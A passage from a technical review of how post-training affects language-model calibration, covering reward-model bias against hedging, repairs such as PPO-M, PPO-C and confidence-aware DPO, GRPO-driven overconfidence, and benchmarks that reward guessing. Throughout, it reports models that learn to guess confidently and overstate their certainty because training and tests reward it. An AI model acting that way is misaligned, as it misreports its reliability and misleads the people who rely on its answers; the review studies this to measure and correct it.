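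Emphatic wrong answers can lead people to make worse choices even after the errors stop. Further groups of 25 played 50 rounds, with feedback after each one. When the AI's phrasing always matched its accuracy, participants made the right choice in 97% of rounds. Another group saw five emphatic wrong answers among the first 20 questions. It averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the later ones, when the phrasing was accurate again. A group that instead saw five needlessly hedged right answers did worse at first, averaging 66%, but then recovered to 98%. The groups were small, and the team dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones.

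### Hedging in newer reward models

Reward models have since improved considerably, but they are still biased against hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the current rankings, on factual, reasoning and mathematics questions. They compared "The answer is X" with the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last.

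Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in ranking it above a direct wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points, while the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested lost only 9.4. That model's accuracy was about 50% even without hedges, so it had little to lose, and the smaller drop doesn't show better judgement. Its mild bias with complete answers also suggests that the tests with bare opening phrases overstated the problem.

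The preference for confident answers could be nearly absolute. On mathematics questions, one of the models, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both replies gave the same wrong answer, it scored the hedged one higher in only 0.7% of cases.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining the models. They averaged the models' internal activations separately for hedged and direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted the part of each new activation that lay along this direction. Each model's average penalty fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

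Numerical or graded confidence was harder to repair. The team attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" to answers and treated the label a reward model scored highest as its confidence. They then measured how well this confidence correlated with whether the model had identified the right answer. Removing the corresponding directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In the second model, the directions apparently contained useful information about correctness as well as bias. The team did not train a language model with the repaired reward models, so it is unclear how much the repair would improve the calibration of the model that people use.

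### Why vague answers can still score well

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) seems to have found the opposite, that reward models favour vague answers. The team rewrote replies to exaggerate a single feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and compared the reward models' scores with human raters' choices. On vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters in more than half of the comparisons, because they favoured vague replies much more often than people did.

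The two results are compatible because the team uses "vague" to mean making many general claims instead of a few specific ones, not expressing doubt. In its example, a specific reply explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague version claims that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. Both replies are plain statements with no "perhaps" or "I think", and plain statements scored highest in the test by Zhou and colleagues.

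A hedge signals that a specific claim may be wrong, whereas a vague reply avoids specific claims. The team suggests that vague replies may have done well in the training data because they are harder to prove false. If so, the two biases work together, since a model can avoid errors by being less specific but loses points for expressing doubt. Such a model might even be well calibrated, because broad claims are usually true, but its answers would be less useful.

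Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on research questions that call for detailed explanations, whereas Fein and colleagues used questions with short, checkable answers. Neither team varied hedging and vagueness together, so the account of how the two combine is an inference.

Both biases seem to exaggerate weaker patterns in the data. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, the correlation between a feature and the preferred reply was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. To correct this, they created more training pairs in which the rejected reply had the unwanted feature. For vagueness, this reduced disagreement with raters by 22.8 percentage points.

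### Teaching the reward model when to accept confidence

The first repair that Leng and colleagues propose, PPO-M, uses the same idea of extra training pairs, but for confidence ratings. They collected preference pairs from 12 public datasets, about 2,500 from each, and favoured pairs with a large difference in quality. They made four versions of each pair: the better reply with a high and a low rating, and the worse reply with a high and a low rating. They then trained an existing reward model $R$ further with the loss

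$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(\text{better, high}) - R(\text{better, low})\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(R(\text{worse, low}) - R(\text{worse, high})\bigr).$$

The first term rewards high confidence in the better reply, and the second rewards low confidence in the worse one. After this training, the reward model gave more points to low confidence ratings on worse replies and ranked replies without ratings about as well as before. The team then ran PPO with the corrected reward model.

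The loss calibrates the reward model but does not lead the language model to give moderate ratings. Suppose the reward model cannot tell certain replies apart, and 70% of them are the better reply in their pair. Its score for a high rating then settles ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 above its score for a low rating. A language model that maximizes this reward will always give these replies a high rating. The training data also contain no ratings of 4, 5 or 6, so the reward model never learns how to score them.

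### Adjusting the reward during training

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is. It removes the confidence rating from the reply, gets a score $\hat r$ for the rest, and then calculates the reward as

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w$ is a weight that the team set to 2. The reward model never sees the rating, so its bias can't affect the result. A reply without a rating counts as $s = 0.5$, which leaves its score unchanged.

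For example, suppose the average score is 1, a good answer scores 2 and a bad one scores 0.

| Answer | Score without rating | Reward at 90% confidence | Reward at 30% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 2 + 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 2.8 | 2 + 2 × 1 × (−0.2) = 1.6 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 + 2 × (−1) × 0.4 = −0.8 | 0 + 2 × (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.4 |

Confidence raises the reward for the good answer and lowers it for the bad one. The reward is linear in $s$, so the best rating is always 0 or 1. If an answer has a 70% chance of scoring 2 and a 30% chance of scoring 0, the expected adjustment is 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) × (s − 0.5) = 0.8(s − 0.5), so a model maximizing it would state full confidence instead of 70%. Like the linear score, the adjustment is not a proper scoring rule.

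Another problem at $w = 2$ is that a model stating zero confidence earns the average reward for any answer, however bad, because the formula reduces to $r = \bar r$. This may explain why higher weights improved calibration but somewhat reduced quality. As $w$ rose from 0.5 to 2, ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.155 to 0.046, while the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation, fell from 8.03 to 7.87.

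### Applying the correction to DPO

The third repair adds the two confidence comparisons from PPO-M to the ordinary DPO loss. The extra terms act directly on the probability that the language model writes a high or low confidence rating after a given reply. The ordinary DPO term stays to preserve the effects of the model's earlier training.

Leng and colleagues started with a Mistral 7B model already trained with DPO. As a control, they trained the same model further with DPO on the same pairs without the confidence terms. The table shows these results and those for PPO on Llama 3 8B, for models that answered without written reasoning.

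| Model and training | CommonsenseQA: ECE | Accuracy | AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 0.208 | 71.8% | 0.589 | 0.461 | 41.1% | 0.551 |
| Llama, ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.582 | 0.425 | 46.5% | 0.544 |
| Llama, PPO that asks for confidence, uncorrected | 0.222 | 77.5% | 0.511 | 0.548 | 44.1% | 0.525 |
| Llama, corrected reward model (PPO-M) | 0.121 | 77.1% | 0.557 | 0.399 | 47.0% | 0.581 |
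| Llama, adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 0.046 | 77.0% | 0.584 | 0.349 | 44.6% | 0.486 |
| Mistral, DPO | 0.177 | 76.8% | 0.574 | 0.291 | 61.8% | 0.573 |
| Mistral, further ordinary DPO | 0.116 | 77.7% | 0.549 | 0.212 | 64.9% | 0.567 |
| Mistral, DPO with confidence terms | 0.051 | 76.7% | 0.617 | 0.104 | 66.1% | 0.623 |

All three repairs lowered ECE with little change in accuracy. In the DPO control, the extra preference pairs alone produced slightly under half of the drop. The confidence terms accounted for the rest and also raised AUROC. AUROC rose most on GSM8K with written reasoning, from 0.525 to 0.718.

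The two PPO repairs had different effects on discrimination. With PPO-C, AUROC barely changed on CommonsenseQA and fell to slightly below chance on TruthfulQA. Most of the improvement in ECE seems to come from generally lower confidence ratings. When a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For PPO-C, average confidence is therefore about 82% on CommonsenseQA, close to the model's accuracy of 77%. On GSM8K, when the model answered without showing its working, average confidence is about 91%, although only about 10% of its answers were right.

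The results may also depend on training details. When Leng and colleagues combined PPO-M with PPO-C, ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.177, about the same as with ordinary PPO. This is surprising because PPO-C hides the rating from the reward model, so the choice of reward model should have mattered little. The corrected reward model may produce scores on a different scale, or results may vary widely between runs.

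### A score is not a check of the answer

All three repairs assume that a reply deserves confidence if it is preferred or scores above average. Raters and reward models also respond to style, length and tone, so a well-written wrong answer can easily score above average. In the example above, a polished wrong answer with a score of 2 would receive 2.8 points at 90% confidence, but only 1.6 if the model expressed its doubts. More effective training on this reward would make the model more confident in the errors that reward models miss.

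Leng and colleagues reduced this problem in PPO-M by excluding pairs of responses that differed only slightly in quality. In one mathematics dataset, for instance, many of these pairs reached the same answer by different routes, and the model shouldn't learn to doubt a correct solution because raters preferred another. The filter can't remove pairs in which raters clearly preferred a wrong answer.

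Reward models often prefer a wrong answer to a correct one on questions with definite answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four question sets. Averaged across the sets, the models ranked an unhedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one about 50% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) avoids this problem by comparing a model's stated confidence with whether its answer is correct, but it needs questions with known answers. The repairs to the reward model don't need known answers, so developers can also use them on open-ended requests.

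## Reasoning models trained on right-or-wrong rewards

A model can become overconfident without anyone rating its replies. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers, so raters' preference for confident language plays no part. The problem is that a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer.

### Tests on which guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, whose error bound implies that a calibrated base model must get some facts wrong, also argue that post-training rarely teaches models to admit what they don't know because developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model estimates that its answer has a chance $p$ of being right, it can expect $p$ points for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above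 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher on every test that marks answers only right or wrong, so a developer who picks models by their test scores will pick the guesser. Of ten popular benchmarks the team checked, nine give no credit for abstaining, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies on a scale from 1 to 10, but the team suspects that even there "I don't know" may score below a fair reply with invented details. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails.

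This explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but a model can guess without being overconfident. A student who guesses on an exam usually knows it is a guess, and a model could likewise offer a birthday while giving it a probability of 0.3%. The scoring can distort the probabilities themselves only if the model is trained on it.

### Announcing the threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to tell the model the price. The instructions for each question would state a threshold $t$ and ask for an answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score is

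$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 0.75, but a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.) The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold | Penalty | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
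| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer under the first two rules and abstain under the third. Overconfidence now lowers the score. If the model is 80% sure but right only 60% of the time, it will answer at the 0.75 threshold expecting to gain 0.20 points, but will lose 0.60 points on average.

The SAT once penalized wrong answers, and India's engineering entrance exam has done so too. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to choose one level of caution, whereas a model that is told the threshold can adjust and be the best at every threshold. They want these changes made to the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, instead of to separate hallucination tests that few developers optimize for.

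They call the desired behavior behavioral calibration, meaning that at each threshold $t$ the model answers when its chance of being right is above $t$ and abstains when it is below. (Their sentence has the inequality reversed.) An examiner can check this without reading any probabilities. Of the questions a model answers at $t = 0.5$ but declines at $t = 0.75$, it should get between 50% and 75% right. The check also avoids the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways.

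The scheme is closely related to the Brier score. Multiply all the points by $1-t$, which changes no decision, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$. If a model acts as though its confidence were $q$, it answers whenever $t < q$, and its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^q (p - t)\,dt \;=\; \tfrac12 p^2 - \tfrac12 (q-p)^2 .$$

The loss from misjudging is half the squared gap between $q$ and $p$, so the best policy is to act on the true probability. A single threshold is a much weaker test because it checks only whether the model's probability falls on the correct side.

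### From test scores to training rewards

RLVR uses the usual exam scoring as a training signal. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Suppose eight samples contain one lucky right guess, five wrong answers and two admissions of ignorance. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the lucky guess gets +2.65 and each of the other seven gets −0.38, which means training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer.

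Among questions that a model cannot tell apart, such a reward also favors giving the most likely answer every time, as the proof at the start showed. For whole solutions, the reward requires only that the model never write a wrong one. If a problem has two correct solutions, a model that writes each half the time earns the full reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that, without a term that rewards variety, any model that maximizes the reward puts all its probability on a single correct solution. Its proof shows that such a model earns the maximum reward, but many others do too.

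A model's certainty is justified on questions it always answers correctly, so overconfidence must arise on other questions. Ma and colleagues argue that a network's outputs change gradually with its input, while correctness can change abruptly. A model that has become certain on its training problems will therefore also be nearly certain on similar new ones, some of which have different answers. This rough explanation is plausible, but it doesn't predict how large the effect will be.

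To measure the effect, the team trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using the model's mode without extended thinking, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. The table averages the results over the five sets. (Two of the averages that the team prints differ slightly from these.)

| Confidence measure | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.776 |
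| Token probability | After | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.749 |
| Stated by the model | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated by the model | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE fell on both measures because the model got more answers right. Ma and colleagues still conclude that training made overconfidence worse, because positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probability. Under the formula they give, positive calibration error is one part of ECE and can't be larger than it, so they must have calculated it another way, perhaps by averaging over the overconfident bins alone. If so, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in those bins, even though the model as a whole became better calibrated.

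The fall in AUROC is a clearer sign of harm, especially for stated confidence. After training, the model's ratings of its own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, and temperature scaling cannot fix that.

### How a proper reward can still go wrong

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that replacing a right-or-wrong reward with a proper scoring rule can fix overconfidence, depending on the training algorithm. They used questions whose outcomes are truly uncertain, where the model has to state the probability of a "yes", and rewarded it with the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule.

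They began with a toy model that had to learn the rate of "yes" answers in each of 20 categories from a total of 10,000 questions. It could state any probability from 0.01 to 0.99. After training with GRPO, it stated 0.99 for every category whose true rate was above one half and 0.01 for every category below. With PPO, or with a simpler method that subtracts the average reward of the other samples, it learned the true rates. ECE was 0.239 with GRPO and at most 0.005 with the other two methods.

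The result also held for a real language model and real data. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B on laboratory results to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. On genes it had not seen, ECE was 0.292 with GRPO and about 0.04 with the alternatives. Accuracy at a 50% cutoff was almost the same for all of them, so a developer watching only accuracy would have missed the difference in calibration.

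The culprit is the division by the standard deviation. Take an event with a true chance of 0.7, and suppose half the samples in a group state 0.6 and half state 0.8. If the event happens, the rewards are ln 0.6 = −0.51 and ln 0.8 = −0.22. If it does not, they are ln 0.4 = −0.92 and ln 0.2 = −1.61. The gap between the two statements is larger in the second case, and this is how the logarithmic score punishes excess confidence. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into the same +1 and −1. The average signal for stating 0.8 then becomes

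$$0.7 \times (+1) + 0.3 \times (-1) = +0.4,$$

whereas without the division it is 0.7 × 0.144 − 0.3 × 0.347 ≈ −0.003, or practically neutral. The normalization has turned a proper score into something close to the linear score, which always favors exaggeration. As the model's statements move up, the same bias keeps pushing them further.

When Bereket and Leskovec removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation and changed nothing else, ECE fell to 0.002 in the toy experiment and 0.036 on the gene data, so the division caused the overconfidence in these runs. It is not the cause under a right-or-wrong reward, because it only rescales a signal that already favors certainty. The division matters most to developers who try to fix calibration by changing the reward while keeping standard GRPO.

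### An answer token that copies the reasoning

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon traced where the extreme probabilities appear in a reasoning model's output. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions and content moderation, in which the model labels a prompt "safe" or "unsafe". They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token, after any reasoning.

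They trained each model on 500 examples per task, once with SFT on the bare answers and once with GRPO, which let the model reason before answering. The table shows accuracy and ECE for the middle-sized model, along with their fix.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | OpenAI Moderation | OpenBookQA (no training) | XSTest (no training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 77.0%, 0.210 | 74.1%, 0.243 | 88.4%, 0.107 | 80.9%, 0.182 |
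| SFT | 79.1%, 0.088 | 87.5%, 0.053 | 89.8%, 0.048 | 86.2%, 0.083 |
| GRPO | 81.8%, 0.170 | 89.0%, 0.110 | 92.8%, 0.067 | 87.8%, 0.122 |
| GRPO with repair | 79.2%, 0.129 | 89.6%, 0.071 | 93.7%, 0.019 | 87.6%, 0.089 |

GRPO gave better accuracy than SFT but worse calibration. Compared with the released models, it lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test, again mostly by raising accuracy. The released models had already been through post-training and were highly overconfident at the start, so the study shows that RLVR fails to remove overconfidence but can't show that RLVR created it. In the Tülu 3 sequence, where the effect of RLVR can be measured separately, it did less harm than SFT or DPO.

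To see why GRPO did not fix overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question from the released models. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the outputs gave the answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces, and these models produced almost no answers with moderate confidence.

They then tested whether the answer token reflects any judgment of the question. They took questions the model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different question that ended in another answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases and was still almost certain. A model that was judging the question should have been less certain. The team concludes that the answer token only extracts the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability measures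 how clear that conclusion is, not how likely it is to be right.

This finding limits what the answer token can reveal about overconfidence. The model's overall probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ is a sum over all the reasoning $r$ it might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid r, x).$$

If a model reasons its way to "safe" in 60 of 100 attempts and to "unsafe" in the other 40, its answer token has a probability near 1 in each attempt, but its sampled confidence in "safe" is 0.60. The uncertainty is in which reasoning the model samples, so the token probability from a single attempt doesn't show it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that reason before answering are underconfident by the sampled measure, so the same kind of output could look overconfident or underconfident depending on which measure a researcher uses.

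The fix trains the answer token separately with the logarithmic loss, while GRPO still trains every other token. If the chosen option was right, the target puts all the probability on it. If it was wrong, the target gives every option equal probability. The model learns to lower its confidence after reasoning that tends to fail, without switching to an answer that contradicts the reasoning.

This target is not quite a proper one. Suppose that reasoning of a certain kind leads to the right answer with chance $a$, and there are $K$ options. The average target for the chosen option is

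$$a + \frac{1-a}{K},$$

which is 0.775 for $a = 0.7$ and four options, and 0.85 for two. A fully trained model would still be overconfident by 7.5 or 15 points. In practice the repair lowered ECE by up to 8.4 points compared with ordinary GRPO, and accuracy moved by less than three points in either direction. SFT still had the lower ECE in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and its accuracy was usually lower.

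### Reasoning models on factual questions

The Amazon experiments measured single tokens, whereas Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, measured sampled confidence on TriviaQA, with ten answers per question. They compared released reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and grouped them by training method: SFT on long reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or SFT alone on the output of a stronger reasoning model.

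| Reasoning model | Training | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% to 70.8% | 0.146 to 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 54.5% to 34.4% | 0.114 to 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT alone | 60.6% to 62.3% | 0.110 to 0.183 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SFT alone | 64.3% to 58.6% | 0.112 to 0.127 |

All four models that went through the full training sequence, including DeepSeek-R1, became more accurate on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Models trained in the other two ways mostly got worse. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

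Confident guessing explains less of these falls than it appears to. Yao and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including replies that never reach an answer. In 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's errors on SimpleQA, the model kept repeating the same faulty thought. In another 4.6%, its final answer did not match the reasoning before it. The model was overconfident, but on average it was not close to certain. Its average sampled confidence on TriviaQA was at most about 50%, since average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE.

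The comparison is uncontrolled because different companies built these models with different data, and the calibration test includes only one model trained with the full sequence. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that right-or-wrong rewards always make calibration worse. They also complicate the case for SFT. Its logarithmic loss protects calibration when the training examples match the test questions, but these models were trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning and then tested on trivia. They may have learned the stronger model's confidence without acquiring its factual knowledge.

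### When reasoning improves stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result. Reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary models when stating their confidence, and their calibration improved as they reasoned. Qwen3, which can answer with or without extended thinking, was significantly better calibrated with it. To test whether ordinary models could benefit too, the team gave them three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning from a reasoning model and asked them to think the same way. Their calibration also improved, on both question sets and all three measures.

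That last experiment largely reconciles the findings. It traces the benefit to the thinking a model does when it answers, whereas the harm in the earlier studies came from training. Both effects can occur in one model. RLVR may raise its confidence on all its answers, while a long chain of thought, with its second attempts and doubts, gives it a better basis for its estimate. The drop in AUROC that Ma and colleagues found fits this account, because they trained and tested Qwen3-8B without extended thinking.

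The confidence measure also matters. A model that has written "it might also be Brunei" before settling on an answer can take that doubt into account when asked to state its confidence as a number. The probability of the answer token may not reflect the doubt, because the model produces that token after settling on an answer and, if Yaldiz and colleagues are right, only copies the conclusion of its reasoning.

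*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which compares behaviors in the written reasoning of thinking models and ordinary chat models, supports the view that training itself adds little. Expressing confidence that suited the strength of the reasoning was one of the best signs of a right answer, but thinking models did this no more often than chat models. Self-correction was a better sign of a right answer in thinking models than in chat models. Merely acknowledging uncertainty did not help predict right answers in thinking models, so a model that hedges more is not necessarily better at recognizing its own errors.

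A direct test would compare one model's checkpoints from before and after RLVR, each with and without extended thinking, and measure confidence from token probabilities, repeated samples and the model's own statements. If the account above is right, RLVR should raise confidence in both modes, thinking should make stated confidence better calibrated at both checkpoints, and the answer token's probability should stay near 1 after any long reasoning.

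### How often current models guess

The newest models differ widely in how willing they are to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, contains difficult factual questions on subjects from law to software. A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 in the terms of Kalai and colleagues. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how readily a model guesses. It is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model got wrong instead of abstaining or answering in part. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

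The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. The table shows results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and, for the OpenAI models, from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
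| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | about 69% |

The figure for Claude follows from its accuracy of 68% and net score of 46, which imply that it answered 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% without a full answer. The rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without losing accuracy. Those results came from the older version of the test, so the 51% is not comparable with the later 59%.

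Which model is best depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. The table shows both models' scores recalculated under other penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54 | 46 |
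| 3 | 0.75 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 18 | −130 |

The model that guesses more scores higher when errors carry no penalty, as Kalai and colleagues predict, but it scores lower once the penalty for an error is a little over half a point. The rows for penalties of 3 and 9 are unfair to Claude in one respect, because it wasn't told about those penalties and might have abstained more if it had been. Running the same questions with the confidence threshold in the prompt would settle whether either model is behaviorally calibrated.

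A high guessing rate does not prove overconfidence. A model that has 60% confidence in every answer, and is right 60% of the time, should answer every question under this scoring. Its failures would then all be wrong answers, so its guessing rate would be 100%. Similarly, a very low rate can come from a model that declines questions it would have answered correctly.

At least one prominent leaderboard has started to change its scoring. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the firm's main index, and avoiding wrong answers, measured as one minus the guessing rate, counts for another 5%. For a model that gets 60% of the questions right and 20% wrong, answering one more question raises the index only if the model is more than about 77% sure.

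## ChatGPT and GPT-3: asking and training a model to state its confidence

A leaderboard that penalizes wrong answers can push a model to abstain, but a person who receives an answer still needs to know how far to trust it. Many commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities, so the direct approach is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried this on ChatGPT and other chat models in *Just Ask for Calibration* and found that the stated numbers were often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Newer experiments suggest that this result is much less general than it first appeared. Other researchers have instead trained models to estimate their confidence, beginning with GPT-3.

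### Asking ChatGPT for a number

The team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo (the model behind ChatGPT), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (a set of science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. The basic prompt asked only for the model's best guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess was correct. A variant asked for two or four guesses, each with its own probability, and the team kept the guess with the highest probability. The idea came from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

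The team needed the models' own probabilities for comparison, but most of the companies did not provide them, so the team used sampled confidence from ten replies to each question. Later papers often cite the result as a comparison with token probability. The table shows ECE for sampled confidence and for the basic prompt, with ECE after temperature scaling in brackets. The team fitted the temperature on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest.

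| Model | Confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sampled | 0.140 (0.097) | 0.256 (0.180) | 0.451 (0.317) |
| ChatGPT | Stated | 0.068 (0.076) | 0.234 (0.084) | 0.389 (0.256) |
| GPT-4 | Sampled | 0.078 (0.067) | 0.219 (0.165) | 0.445 (0.334) |
| GPT-4 | Stated | 0.024 (0.038) | 0.201 (0.084) | 0.350 (0.156) |
| Claude 1 | Sampled | 0.074 (0.079) | 0.216 (0.149) | 0.432 (0.304) |
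| Claude 1 | Stated | 0.049 (0.059) | 0.265 (0.103) | 0.440 (0.134) |
| Claude 2 | Sampled | 0.089 (0.089) | 0.181 (0.176) | 0.409 (0.368) |
| Claude 2 | Stated | 0.072 (0.071) | 0.204 (0.054) | 0.345 (0.115) |
| Llama 2 70B | Sampled | 0.151 (0.124) | 0.266 (0.189) | 0.405 (0.361) |
| Llama 2 70B | Stated | 0.071 (0.067) | 0.196 (0.053) | 0.386 (0.172) |

For ChatGPT and GPT-4, the stated numbers had the lower ECE on every question set, with and without scaling. Asking for four guesses helped much more on the harder sets. ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.065 on SciQ and from 0.389 to 0.203 on TruthfulQA. The two Claude models gave mixed results before scaling. Their answers were sampled from only the most likely tokens, up to 70% of the total probability. This makes repeated answers agree more often, so it probably exaggerated the models' sampled confidence.

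Much of the advantage of stated confidence came from its overall level rather than from better separating right answers from wrong ones. After scaling, ChatGPT's Brier score on TriviaQA was 0.138 with stated confidence and 0.142 with sampled confidence. Stated confidence was slightly worse for GPT-4 (0.084 against 0.077) and clearly worse for Llama 2 (0.186 against 0.156). GPT-4's stated confidence gave a large gain only on TruthfulQA, where the score fell from 0.362 to 0.227.

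Asking ChatGPT for its answer first and its probability in a second turn nearly doubled its ECE on TriviaQA, from 0.068 to 0.131. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Phrases such as "Almost certain" worked about as well as numbers, and gave ChatGPT an ECE of only 0.125 on TruthfulQA when the team set each phrase's probability to the accuracy of answers given with that phrase on other TruthfulQA questions. Setting the probabilities this way is already a recalibration, since it needs labelled questions like the ones in the test.

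### Why stated and sampled confidence can part

Sampled confidence estimates $P(a \mid q)$, the probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $q$. Stated confidence comes from $P(c \mid q, a)$, the probability that the model writes the confidence $c$ after that question and answer. Preference training acts directly on $P(a \mid q)$. In the DPO example, 70% of raters prefer one answer, and training pushed its probability close to 1. Unless the training replies contain confidence ratings, that calculation doesn't prevent the model from writing "70%" after the answer.

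A model's stated confidence can therefore keep information that sharpening has removed from its answer probabilities, but it may not. The same weights produce both the answer and the stated confidence, and reward models favour high confidence ratings. There may also be little information to keep, because the base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested already stated badly calibrated percentages.

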